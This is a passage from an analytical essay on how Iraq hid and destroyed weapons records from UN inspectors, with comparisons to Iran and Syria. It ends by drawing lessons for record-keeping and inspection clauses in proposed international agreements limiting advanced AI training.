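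Counting back three years from the end of inspections, the spying operation would have begun around the start of 1996, when the concealment searches began. If so, Iraq's charge was at least partly true when Ekeus rejected it. The operation also weakens the inference UNSCOM had drawn from Iraq's obstruction, because Iraq had good reason to keep these teams away from its security services even if it had no weapons to hide. The spying did not excuse Iraq's false statements about its weapons, and Iraq had made most of those statements before the operation began. The spying also did not change what inspectors had filmed on 17 September 1997.

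The operation still damaged UNSCOM's position. The inspectors had asked Iraq to open its most secret offices on the assurance that they wanted only weapons information. UNSCOM could not honour that assurance if it did not know what some of its own team members and equipment were doing.

### The end of inspections

On 31 October 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM altogether. On 14 November, under threat of air strikes, it withdrew both this decision and the one of August and promised full cooperation. Butler tested the promise by requesting documents and explanations on all three kinds of weapon and on concealment. He did so in letters of 17, 18 and 19 November, which appear in UNSCOM (1998). Iraq replied to the first two letters on 19 November.

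The two sides gave the Council opposite accounts of the following weeks. Aziz wrote on 14 December that Iraq had cooperated fully. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he complained that a large concealment team had arrived without the agreed notice and behaved in an "intrusive and provocative manner". The next day Butler reported, in a letter reprinted in Butler's *The Iraq Crisis* (1998), that without full cooperation UNSCOM could not carry out its disarmament work or give the Council the assurances it needed.

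Butler withdrew his staff, and American and British forces bombed Iraq in mid-December. Iraq then declared that UNSCOM would never resume its work there (*Diplomatic Attempts Begin to Resuscitate Iraq-UN Cooperation*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). UNSCOM's inspectors did not return, and Iraq kept the Air Force document.

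## What was found after 2002, and what missing records had shown

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away, and an American-led coalition invaded the following March. Both the inspectors and the investigators who came after the invasion found records that Iraqis had hidden. Neither group found the weapons stocks that UNSCOM had suspected, because Iraq had destroyed almost all of them in 1991. For most of the 1990s, Iraq had been hiding records of programmes that had largely ended.

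### Papers in homes and gardens

On 16 January 2003, inspectors from UNMOVIC and the IAEA searched the Baghdad home of an Iraqi physicist and took about 3,000 pages, many of them on using lasers to enrich uranium. Hans Blix, who now headed UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 27 January that the find supported an old suspicion that Iraq was spreading documents among private homes. Iraqi officials replied that research staff sometimes took work home. Both explanations were plausible, because Kamel had described an order to take documents home and scientists also keep copies of their own work. In February Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, reported that the papers seemed to be the physicist's personal files. They added some detail about work the IAEA already knew of and did not change its conclusions.

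Blix also told the Council in January that Iraq had given UNMOVIC the Air Force document it had taken back from inspectors in 1998. The number of chemical bombs the document recorded as dropped on Iran differed from the number Iraq had declared by about 6,500.

Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge research, had a more important collection of centrifuge drawings and parts buried in his garden, which he gave to the Americans after the invasion. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a volume of its 2004 report, Kamel ordered in 1991 that a senior scientist keep at least one set of all the nuclear documents and some of the equipment. Obeidi's collection probably began with that order.

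By 1997 the IAEA had a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme, but it was troubled by gaps in the centrifuge papers. Iraq never handed over a full set of the documents that German engineers had supplied. Some of these may have been in Obeidi's garden. If so, the IAEA was right to suspect that the papers still existed, and they would have helped Iraq to start again. But Iraq would also have had to redevelop the technology, build thousands of centrifuges and produce tonnes of uranium gas to feed them. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had begun this work.

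It is unclear whether the government knew about such collections. Besides Obeidi, the Survey Group identified an engineer who had kept papers and parts from the electromagnetic enrichment programme. The group wrote in one part of its report that the two men were apparently acting on their own, and in another that the men said they had official approval. Both statements may be true, because a scientist who obeyed Kamel's order in 1991 would have been breaking the later orders to hand everything in. By then he could not produce the papers without admitting he had kept them.

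### Ash in Baghdad

Iraqis kept destroying records during and after the invasion. David Kay, who had led the inspectors in the Baghdad car park in 1991, now directed the Iraq Survey Group's search. In his *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*, Kay (2003) told Congress about offices where someone had burned specific files and wrecked the computers.

Looters had stripped the SAAD Center, part of a nuclear design centre in Baghdad, and someone had deliberately destroyed documents there. Investigators recovered others that were untouched. Air strikes had wrecked the upper floors of the Revolutionary Command Council's headquarters, but the basement archive had no fire damage. On its orderly shelves, investigators found small piles of ash where someone had burned single documents or binders. Someone had also destroyed the hard drives, although an ordinary looter would have taken the computers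 to sell. In July 2003, three months after Baghdad fell, a team at Abu Ghraib prison found a pile of ash that was still warm.

Kay saw a systematic effort to erase evidence from places suspected of weapons work. The destruction looks deliberate, but that does not show what the files contained. Some of the files burned in the Baath Party's intelligence building appeared to be financial and intelligence records. Officials at a prison where the regime had tortured and killed people had reasons to burn papers that were unrelated to weapons. In September 1997, UNSCOM had likewise filmed Iraqis burning files that it could not identify.

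### What the Iraq Survey Group concluded

In October 2003 Kay told Congress that his teams had not yet found any stocks of weapons, but he would not rule them out. Iraq had about 130 ammunition depots holding an estimated 600,000 tons of shells, rockets and bombs, and his teams had not yet examined about 120 of them. Iraq had often stored unmarked chemical munitions in the same depots as ordinary ones. In January 2004 Kay told Congress that almost everyone, himself included, had been wrong to believe that Iraq had such stocks.

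The Iraq Survey Group published its main report that autumn. *Regime Strategic Intent* describes Iraq's weapons capability as "essentially destroyed in 1991". The group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme that year and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. It also found a small number of old chemical munitions, and American forces recovered almost 5,000 more between 2004 and 2011. These were leftovers from the 1980s, many of them corroded, and not a reserve kept ready for use. UNSCOM had therefore been right that Iraq's accounts were incomplete, although what remained was much less dangerous than it had feared.

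In 2002 Iraq began producing the Al Samoud II missile, which flew up to 183 kilometres in tests, breaking the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq declared these missiles and began destroying them under UNMOVIC's direction on 1 March 2003.

The Survey Group could not search all of Iraq, so it compared several kinds of evidence. Its staff visited sites, translated captured documents and interviewed the men who had run the weapons programmes and the security services. They gave some prisoners written "homework" and checked the answers against documents and other witnesses' accounts. When they showed Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan a captured paper about his part in allocating oil contracts, he described the corruption in detail.

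Many of the prisoners feared prosecution and so had a reason to deny knowing about weapons, but a prisoner who knew of a hidden stock could also have hoped for better treatment by revealing it. After more than a year of interviews, nobody had led the Americans to one, which is strong evidence that there were no hidden stocks. The Survey Group had weaker evidence for its conclusion that Saddam meant to rebuild his weapons after sanctions ended. It found no written plan and relied on what his lieutenants remembered or had assumed.

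Saddam had also recorded many of his meetings, and coalition forces captured the tapes. Pauly (2025) draws on them in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter on Iraq in *The art of coercion*. In one recording from 1998, Saddam told his colleagues that they might suspect him of still hiding chemical weapons and missiles. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said. He could have been lying, but he had less reason to lie there than in public.

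The captured records are also relevant to UNSCOM's theory that an organisation was still hiding weapons after 1995. In a review that Pauly quotes, the CIA concluded that "major concealment operations ended in 1995". It came to regard the chicken-farm handover as a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. Days after Kamel fled, the Iraqi official responsible for dealing with the inspectors listed the programmes Kamel knew about and what Iraq had not declared. Pauly writes that Iraq then disclosed everything on the list. However, Iraq was still hiding individual documents, and in 1998 it set up a new committee to do so.

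### Why Iraq hid the records of finished programmes

Some of the hidden documents had nothing to do with weapons. Two senior officers of the Special Security Organization told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam's son Qusay had ordered them to keep a range of papers from the inspectors, including Saddam's orders, war plans, staff rosters, financial data and anything about his family. Officers took these papers home and brought them back once the inspectors had left. Another officer recalled being told to hide files on prisoners and human rights violations.

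To inspectors outside the gate, this would have looked exactly like the removal of weapons files. The desire to protect the regime probably best explains the confrontations of 1996 to 1998, when UNSCOM was trying to enter the offices of the president's guards. It also fits the Survey Group's finding that Iraqi intelligence officers believed all foreign inspectors were spies. But it does not explain why Iraq withheld files about missile fuel or biological bombs.

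Those files fit better with a fear of punishment for past lies. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), further admissions by Iraq's leaders made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Jaffar, the head of the nuclear programme, later recalled that "one cover-up led to another," in a passage from Gudrun Harrer's history of the IAEA inspections that is reproduced in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (Milan, 2020).

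Iraq's leaders were recorded in May 1995 discussing whether to admit to the biological programme. Kamel asked Saddam, "is it better for us to announce it or stay secretive?" Tariq Aziz wanted to admit it, because he thought this would let France and Russia argue for lifting sanctions. Kamel advised against revealing that Iraq had put the agents into weapons. *Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), a seminar based partly on the private archives of Iraqi officials, explains that he did so because Iraq had hidden its biological weapons inside its declarations on chemical weapons, and admitting to them would reopen those declarations. The leaders compromised on the partial admission that Iraq made that July.

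UNSCOM had suspected Iraq of keeping missiles partly because it could not verify Iraq's claim to have destroyed the missile propellant. According to the CIA review that Pauly cites, Iraq was hiding documents about how it had used and destroyed the propellant. These would have supported its claim, but they would also have revealed that before 1991 Iraq had made its own oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn. Kay heard from several sources that Iraq had never admitted this because it feared losing the factory, which it also needed for ordinary explosives.

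Husam Amin, who headed the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, gave the Iraq Survey Group a similar explanation for the Air Force document. He said the leadership feared that Iran would use any record of chemical attacks to sue for reparations. Aziz's explanation was that the document contained sensitive military details. After inspectors found it, Saddam ordered a committee to purge the military industries of records of past banned programmes. The committee's staff destroyed spare copies of documents that Iraq had already declared and hid others that would cause trouble. Some financial papers were too valuable to destroy but too controversial to declare, so the staff put them in a lockbox kept by an intelligence agent.

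Iraq also had less and less reason to expect a reward for honesty. Pauly argues that threats work only if the target believes complying will end the punishment. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. This helps explain Iraq's behaviour in the late 1990s, but not the false declarations of April 1991, which Iraq made before it had seen how the Council would respond.

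The hope of restarting the programmes explains more of what happened in 1991, when Iraq kept its technical papers and gave them to security officers. In 1993, Kamel told weapons scientists that the programmes would resume once UNSCOM left. But the same hope seems to have made Saddam less willing to keep documents. His secretary wrote that Saddam told scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds", and Aziz said that Saddam preferred this because inspectors could find papers. Obeidi, who helped to disguise the centrifuge laboratory, at first thought he was protecting a programme that would resume. Pauly reports that by 1993 Obeidi saw the deceptions more as a reaction to foreign pressure.

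The best-known explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical weapons. UN inspectors suggested this to Washington and London as early as 1992, according to Braut-Hegghammer. The Survey Group considered Iran his main reason for wanting such weapons. In 2004 he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. But he said this in captivity, and he was talking about the years when Iraq refused all inspections. Pauly found no new evidence for the theory in the captured records. The theory is also hard to reconcile with Iraq's repeated public statements that it had no such weapons.

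By 2002 Saddam had trouble getting his officials to cooperate. In December he told senior commanders to open everything to the inspectors, including battle plans if they asked. Braut-Hegghammer found that ministers spent hours pleading with staff to believe such orders were genuine. Some staff still hid documents, to sell them or because they expected the regime to fall. Some senior officials doubted Saddam's word that Iraq had no weapons. The minister for military industry told the Iraq Survey Group he began to wonder whether Saddam was hiding something, because he could not see why President George W. Bush would otherwise be so sure.

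The officials' caution is understandable, since their orders had been contradictory for years. Employees of the military industries had signed statements accepting the death penalty if they broke the UN's rules. But according to Amin, a court imprisoned the brigadier who had failed to hide the Air Force document during the hour or more that inspectors waited at the gate. An official who found an old weapons file could be punished for keeping it or for letting an inspector find it, so burning it would have seemed safer.

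Efforts to cooperate could also look like concealment. In January 2003 Amin told Republican Guard commanders that the government would hold them responsible if inspectors found anything suspicious, and they set up committees to make sure no traces of old weapons remained. Officials also received orders not to mention nerve gas in their communications. Braut-Hegghammer interprets these orders as an attempt to avoid trouble, since Iraq had no nerve gas. In February Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the Security Council an intercepted order of this kind as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

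Braut-Hegghammer also found a discussion from early 2002 about publishing Iraq's old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, reveal military details about missiles and break treaties against spreading weapons knowledge, but none objected that it would reveal a current programme. Pauly thinks she puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement and too little on the governments making the threats. The two accounts are mostly compatible, however, because frightened officials had more reason to hide things when their leaders could not tell them what honesty would achieve.

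### How much a missing record proves

So Iraq could fail to produce a record for many reasons other than hiding weapons. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

Suppose inspectors think it equally likely that a country has kept a stock of weapons or destroyed it in secret. They ask for records of the destruction and get none. If the country kept the weapons, the records would be missing 95 per cent of the time, and in the other 5 per cent it would produce a convincing forgery. If it destroyed them in secret, the records would be missing 80 per cent of the time, because it burned them too or because they would reveal some other lie. The probability that it kept the weapons is then:

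(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The missing records have raised the probability only from 50 to 54 per cent. But suppose the inspectors assume that a country without weapons would have been honest throughout, and that an honest country would lack the records only 20 per cent of the time:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83

The inspectors have the same evidence in both cases. The probability rises to 83 per cent in the second only because they left out the possibility that the country had disarmed and lied about it.

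American analysts seem to have made something like this mistake. In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was almost certainly resisting inspectors more to preserve its future options than for fear of revealing past misconduct. Braut-Hegghammer calls this judgement sensible at the time but finds that nobody seriously revisited it. Analysts had good reason to do so after March 1992, when Iraq admitted that it had secretly destroyed weapons. From then on, they knew that Iraq might have neither the weapons nor the records.

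A long list of missing records can also look like stronger evidence than it is. If ten records were missing for ten unrelated reasons, the first set of numbers would raise the probability of hidden weapons to about 85 per cent. But if officials burned all ten because of one order in July 1991, the other nine gaps add no evidence to the first, and the probability stays at 54 per cent. UNSCOM's gaps fell between these two cases. Many resulted from the secret destruction, but Iraq withheld the propellant papers and the Air Force document for separate reasons.

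A 54 per cent chance of hidden weapons would have been a good reason for UNSCOM to keep inspecting rather than certify Iraq as disarmed, but a poor basis for announcing that the weapons existed. Blix drew this distinction in February 2003, when he warned the Security Council not to conclude that chemical agent existed merely because Iraq had not accounted for it. His inspectors had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites by the time they left in March. If a search like that had an even chance of missing a real stock, finding nothing would have lowered the probability of hidden weapons from 54 to about 37 per cent.

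On the first set of numbers, a genuine and convincing record of destruction would have cut the probability of hidden weapons from 50 to 20 per cent, while its absence raised it by only 4 points. UNSCOM was therefore right to keep asking for documents even though it could conclude little from not getting them. The propellant papers might have removed one of its main reasons for suspecting that Iraq still had missiles, but Iraq hid the papers to protect a factory and to keep an older lie from being exposed.

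## What the cases share and where they differ

The main Iraqi cases compare as follows:

| Case | Notice given | Who controlled the exits | What was lost | What survived | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Ghraib, June 1991 | Hours, then three days of refusals | Iraqi guards | The equipment left the site | Photographs of boxed material | American satellite pictures |
| Fallujah, June 1991 | None | Iraqi guards, with a rear exit unknown to the inspectors | The trucks got away | Close photographs of their loads | American intelligence, then a car chase |
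| Secret destruction, 1991 | No inspection took place | Iraq | Proof of what Iraq had destroyed | An inventory, scrap, firing records and a supplier's serial numbers | Iraq's admission in March 1992, then digging and aerial pictures |
| Bomb-design office, 23 September 1991 | None, though Iraq expected a visit | Iraq, once it had expelled the team | Some of the design papers | The papers Iraq returned, and the team's photographs | A defector and other intelligence |
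| PC-3 headquarters, 24–28 September 1991 | None | Iraqi guards, but the inspectors held the papers | Nothing known | Staff and procurement records | A defector and other intelligence |
| Ministry of Agriculture, July 1992 | None, then more than three weeks of refusal | Inspectors watched for 17 days, then Iraq alone | Unknown | No weapons records | A tip that nobody confirmed |
| Chicken farm, August 1995 | Iraq arranged the visit | Iraq | Perhaps a quarter of the hidden papers, by fire | At least half a million pages | Hussein Kamel's defection |
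| Security site in Baghdad, 17 September 1997 | A 50-minute wait at the gate | Iraq | Files that nobody could identify | A videotape of the burning | Inspectors filming through the fence |
| Air Force headquarters, July 1998 | An hour or more at the gate | Iraq | One document, until inspections resumed | The team's notes of its figures | A search |

The PC-3 headquarters inspection was the only case in which the inspectors, who had the papers in their own vehicles, lost nothing they knew of. They also arrived unannounced at Fallujah and the Ministry of Agriculture, but the trucks at Fallujah drove off, and the ministry held no weapons files when they finally searched it. Surprise mattered less than how long Iraq kept control of the material after learning that inspectors wanted it.

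These cases do not show how often Iraq destroyed records, because they leave out any files that officials burned without anyone noticing. Most inspections also passed without trouble, and some papers may have stayed in their cabinets because staff followed the rules.

### How records reached the inspectors

Almost all the important records that survived did so for reasons other than Iraq obeying a duty to preserve them. In September 1991 the bomb-design papers were still in Baghdad because a security chief had run out of time to remove them. The chicken-farm papers survived because of an order to preserve documents, which was meant to keep them from the inspectors.

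Kamel's defection led Iraq to hand over documents mainly because Iraq feared what he might reveal. A defector can have this effect without bringing any documents, but inspectors cannot plan for a defection.

Copies were more dependable, especially when the inspectors made them. Iraq could take back the Air Force document but not the figures the inspectors had written down. Scientists' private copies were much less useful while Saddam Hussein was in power, because the scientists were afraid to hand them over.

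Iraq could not hide, move or destroy the records held by its foreign suppliers. This helps explain why UNSCOM could account for nearly all the imported missiles but for much less of what Iraq had made itself.

Aerial and satellite pictures could cast doubt on an Iraqi account, as at Nibai, and Iraq then had to offer a new one, sometimes with supporting documents. The pictures rarely made up for a missing record.

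After the regime fell, investigators obtained records that earlier inspectors could not get. In the Arms Control Today interview *Searching for the Truth About Iraq's WMD*, David Kay said that scientists whom UNMOVIC had questioned before the war later led his teams to documents and equipment they had hidden. They told him they had not believed UNMOVIC could protect them from the secret police. His teams also gained access to records of discussions about which facilities to leave out of Iraq's last weapons declaration. Kay doubted that the stronger inspection measures proposed in early 2003 would have overcome the scientists' fear.

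This route also came too late. Kay thought the war would have been "completely different" if Blix had been able to tell the Security Council what had become of the missing material.

Iraq handed over documents partly out of obedience. After 1995 it gave UNSCOM contracts, minutes and microfilm, and Iraq's records of missile firings were essential to the missile count. But the army had presumably kept those firing records for its own use, long before any resolution required Iraq to account for its missiles. Iraq complied with its duty to disclose by handing them over. A duty to preserve would have mattered most for records Iraq had no reason of its own to keep, such as proof that it had blown up a warhead.

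### Did the duty fail?

For most of this period, Iraq had no clear duty to preserve documents. Resolution 707 expressly protected only material and equipment, and the 1996 access rules froze movement only during inspections of sites Iraq declared sensitive. This makes it harder to argue that the duty failed simply because Iraq destroyed or removed records whenever it chose.

The resolution did not reliably protect equipment either. In October 1991, two months after the Council passed it, Iraq secretly destroyed five missile launchers. This is better evidence that the resolution failed than any of the burned files, because launchers are plainly equipment and Iraq could not have misunderstood the text. The Al-Farouk factory's promise in 1993 to clear out its documents and the bonfire before the chicken-farm handover also support the view that it failed.

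On a more favourable reading, Iraq's duty not to remove or destroy documents worked indirectly. Inspectors could rarely stop Iraq from removing documents, but they could sometimes prove that it had, and the Council could then punish Iraq without knowing what the papers contained. The clearest such violation was the burning of files during the freeze in September 1997.

Fallujah is the best example of the whole sequence working. The inspectors photographed the removal, the Council condemned Iraq the same day, and Iraq declared its enrichment programme nine days later. But this happened before Resolution 707, when Iraq's offence was refusing access. Fallujah therefore shows that proof of a violation could be powerful, but not that a separate preservation duty was needed. The same is largely true of the car park, where the Council backed the inspectors' right to take documents.

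The indirect reading also depends on the Council being willing to act, and the Council's response weakened as the evidence improved. In January 1993, air strikes followed within days of Iraq's ban on UNSCOM's flights. In June 1996, the Council unanimously demanded access, but this led only to the negotiated access rules.

In October 1997, a month after inspectors had filmed the burning files, the Council passed Resolution 1134, which threatened to ban Iraqi officials from travelling. Five of its fifteen members abstained, including France, Russia and China. The Council imposed the ban unanimously in November, but only after Iraq had said it would expel UNSCOM's American staff. Evidently the members found it easier to agree about an open challenge to the inspections than about another obstructed search. American and British forces bombed Iraq in December 1998 without a new Council vote, and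 the inspections ended.

The divisions had causes beyond the inspections, including disagreement over when to lift sanctions. They gave Iraq less reason to fear the consequences of another violation. American policy on sanctions also reduced what Iraq could gain by stopping its violations.

A duty to preserve documents can also discourage confession, because where removing a file is an offence, an official who removed one and later produces it admits to that offence. The indirect reading leaves out this drawback, though it probably added little in Iraq, where most of the hidden papers would already have exposed a false declaration.

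The favourable reading fits 1991 to early 1993 reasonably well, provided that most of the credit goes to the duty to give access. After 1995 the record looks much more like failure, though this does not mean that the inspections as a whole failed. Kay told Arms Control Today that Iraqis "greatly feared" UNSCOM, and he thought vigorous inspection had led Iraq to get rid of its large stockpiles. He was confident that continued monitoring would have detected a large-scale restart of most programmes, but he was not confident that other governments would have responded. He recalled that the League of Nations had known about German rearmament and done nothing.

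### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors in Iran started from a much better position than UNSCOM did. They had been checking a declared stockpile, which the IAEA estimates included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before June 2025. That would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA has since lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is.

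War interrupted that record when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States later joined in. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

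Iran had a duty much like the one in Resolution 707. On the first day of the attacks, its foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a monitored facility. In August 2025 Iran offered to report on the damaged facilities, but only once the two sides had agreed on a new arrangement. They would then have to negotiate further cooperation. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend its existing obligations.

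The latest reports record no progress. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November. Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

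Bomb damage makes Iran harder to judge than Iraq. Bombing had wrecked Iraqi sites too, but the magnets and files in dispute survived it, and Iraqis moved or destroyed them afterwards. In Iran, nobody outside the government can tell how much material the bombs buried or scattered and how much Iran moved. If inspectors eventually found, say, 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the other 40.9 might be under rubble or in a secret store, and the old inventory could not show which.

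A government that expects more bombing also has a reason to move material and keep its location secret even if it has no plan to build a weapon. Iran's nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran has complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed the need for confidentiality (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Kay thought much of Iraq's concealment in the 1990s was meant to protect sites from American air attack.

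The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board on 19 November that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV, says Iran's ambassador argued that holding Iran responsible for the interruption would reverse cause and effect. The attacks explain why monitoring stopped, but they are a weaker excuse for giving no account of the material a year and a half later. Iran's security argument is strongest for withholding the exact location of its uranium and weaker for withholding the quantity that survived.

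So far, Iran offers little support for the idea that a duty works by making violations punishable. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began. In Baghdad in 1991, the threat of force probably helped the inspectors leave with their documents. Iran, by contrast, has already been bombed, and its government now cites the threat of further force as its reason for refusing to discuss inspections.

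### Syria after Assad

In Syria, inspectors made their breakthroughs after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. Israel had bombed an undeclared reactor there in 2007. According to Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, Assad's government denied any secret nuclear work, obstructed the IAEA's investigation and cleared the site. The IAEA's board found Syria in breach in 2011, but questions about its nuclear work remained unresolved for another fifteen years.

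In 2024, before the change of government, inspectors sampled three places connected with the reactor and found particles of processed uranium at one of them, Arms Control Today (2025) reported. Assad fell that December, and on 17 July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors visited the storage site in August and confirmed about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026). Excavation at the bombed site had also uncovered cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs, even though the site had been cleared earlier. By September the IAEA considered its outstanding questions resolved.

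The search for Syria's chemical weapons has produced many more documents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning them, had said since 2014 that Syria's declaration was incomplete. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By October Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to a Syrian official cited in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). They reportedly cover production, storage and transport, and identify who ordered attacks.

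Assad's officials, like Iraq's, kept many of their weapons programme's records and hid them from inspectors. But the gaps in Syria's declaration concealed weapons, whereas Iraq had destroyed almost all of its stocks years before the 2003 invasion.

Assad's government also seems to have broken a far clearer preservation order than Resolution 707. The OPCW had sealed gas cylinders linked to a 2018 attack in Douma and told Syria not to move them without its written consent. Syria later said that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them about 60 kilometres from where they should have been, according to Al-Bab (2021), a website on the Arab world. The order made the apparent move an obvious violation but did not save the evidence. Penalties did not make Assad's government comply either. The treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021 over its chemical weapons, but it still met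 none of the conditions for restoring them.

Syria's new government has reasons to expose Assad's crimes, just as Iraq had reasons to blame Kamel for the papers at the farm. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. The disclosures are more credible because inspectors examined munitions as well as the papers the government had selected.

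Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In December 2025 the OPCW reminded Syria to preserve suspected weapons sites and provide copies of all their documents. The following month inspectors visited the Aleppo area, where 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location reported to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Israel had also bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect his country ever to produce a completely accurate declaration, partly because of the bombing.

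## What the Iraqi record means for verifying AI agreements

Researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit the most capable AI systems, and all of them depend on checking what happens inside data centres. Much of the evidence would be computer files on the inspected party's machines. Iraq's handling of its documents suggests how such checks could fail, although files differ from paper in ways that help both inspectors and the inspected.

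### What inspectors would check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would limit training, the computation that turns data into a working model. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for leading models in 2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

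Inspectors would need several kinds of record to enforce these limits:

| What inspectors would check | Records they would need | Who else might have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation a run used | Training logs and lists of the jobs the chips ran | A cloud company, or a power company for electricity use |
| Which methods and data went into it | Code and training data | Engineers and data suppliers |
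| What model came out | The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and versions saved during training | Anyone who received the model |
| Where the chips are | Registers, serial numbers and transfer records | Chip makers, server makers and distributors |

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It would update the register every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. Inspectors could also have a declared job rerun to see whether it gives the same result.

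The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a country cannot refuse such an inspection, and stopping one takes three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The AI draft is much weaker. Its council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto an inspection of itself because both would have to agree to each one. After approval, the host would have 24 hours to open the site and could reject individual inspectors. Even the stronger chemical weapons version is untested, because no country has ever used it (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

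Newer work mostly compares and extends such measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals, of which seven include a register of chip locations, six include challenge inspections and five include whistleblower protection. Its comparison has no category for a duty to keep records. Scher comes closest to such a duty, proposing that high-risk organisations keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs and hand over selected records on request. He considers this easier to introduce than resident auditors, but weaker as evidence.

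Iraq plays little part in this literature. Scher and colleagues mention it once, as a precedent for using force, writing that Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM led to the bombing of December 1998. They do not add that inspections ended with the bombing. They also cite Britain's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, much of which concerned Iraq, but only as a source on methods of detection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this led governments to strengthen inspections. Neither work discusses Iraq's documents. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss Iraq, and Wasil and colleagues use Iran as their nuclear case. None of these works compares Iraqi records with AI records, so that comparison is an inference from the history.

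### The same gap as in Resolution 707

The 2025 draft protects chips much more carefully than files. A country could not scrap even a broken chip without supervision and a certificate of destruction. A similar rule, if Iraq had obeyed it, would have prevented the years of argument over the missiles it blew up in secret. But no article expressly requires anyone to keep training logs or code after a run has finished, a weakness the draft shares with Resolution 707.

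This would be easy to fix on paper. The annexes that Scher and colleagues leave for later could list the logs, code, data and saved models that a developer must keep, and for how long. A clear rule would also spare inspectors from having to prove that a deleted file was relevant. The 1996 freeze on movement spared inspectors in Iraq a similar burden.

Even with a clear rule, the host would still hold the files. In September 1991 Iraq kept back only papers that inspectors had left with its officials. The AI draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away from a training site and requires safeguards against copying. These restrictions are reasonable, because training data can include medical records and trade secrets, and a stolen copy of the weights is a working model. But they would rule out removing and copying documents, the two methods that protected them best in Iraq. The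 draft does let the central inspectorate obtain saved versions of a model on request, but this helps only if the developer still has them when the request arrives.

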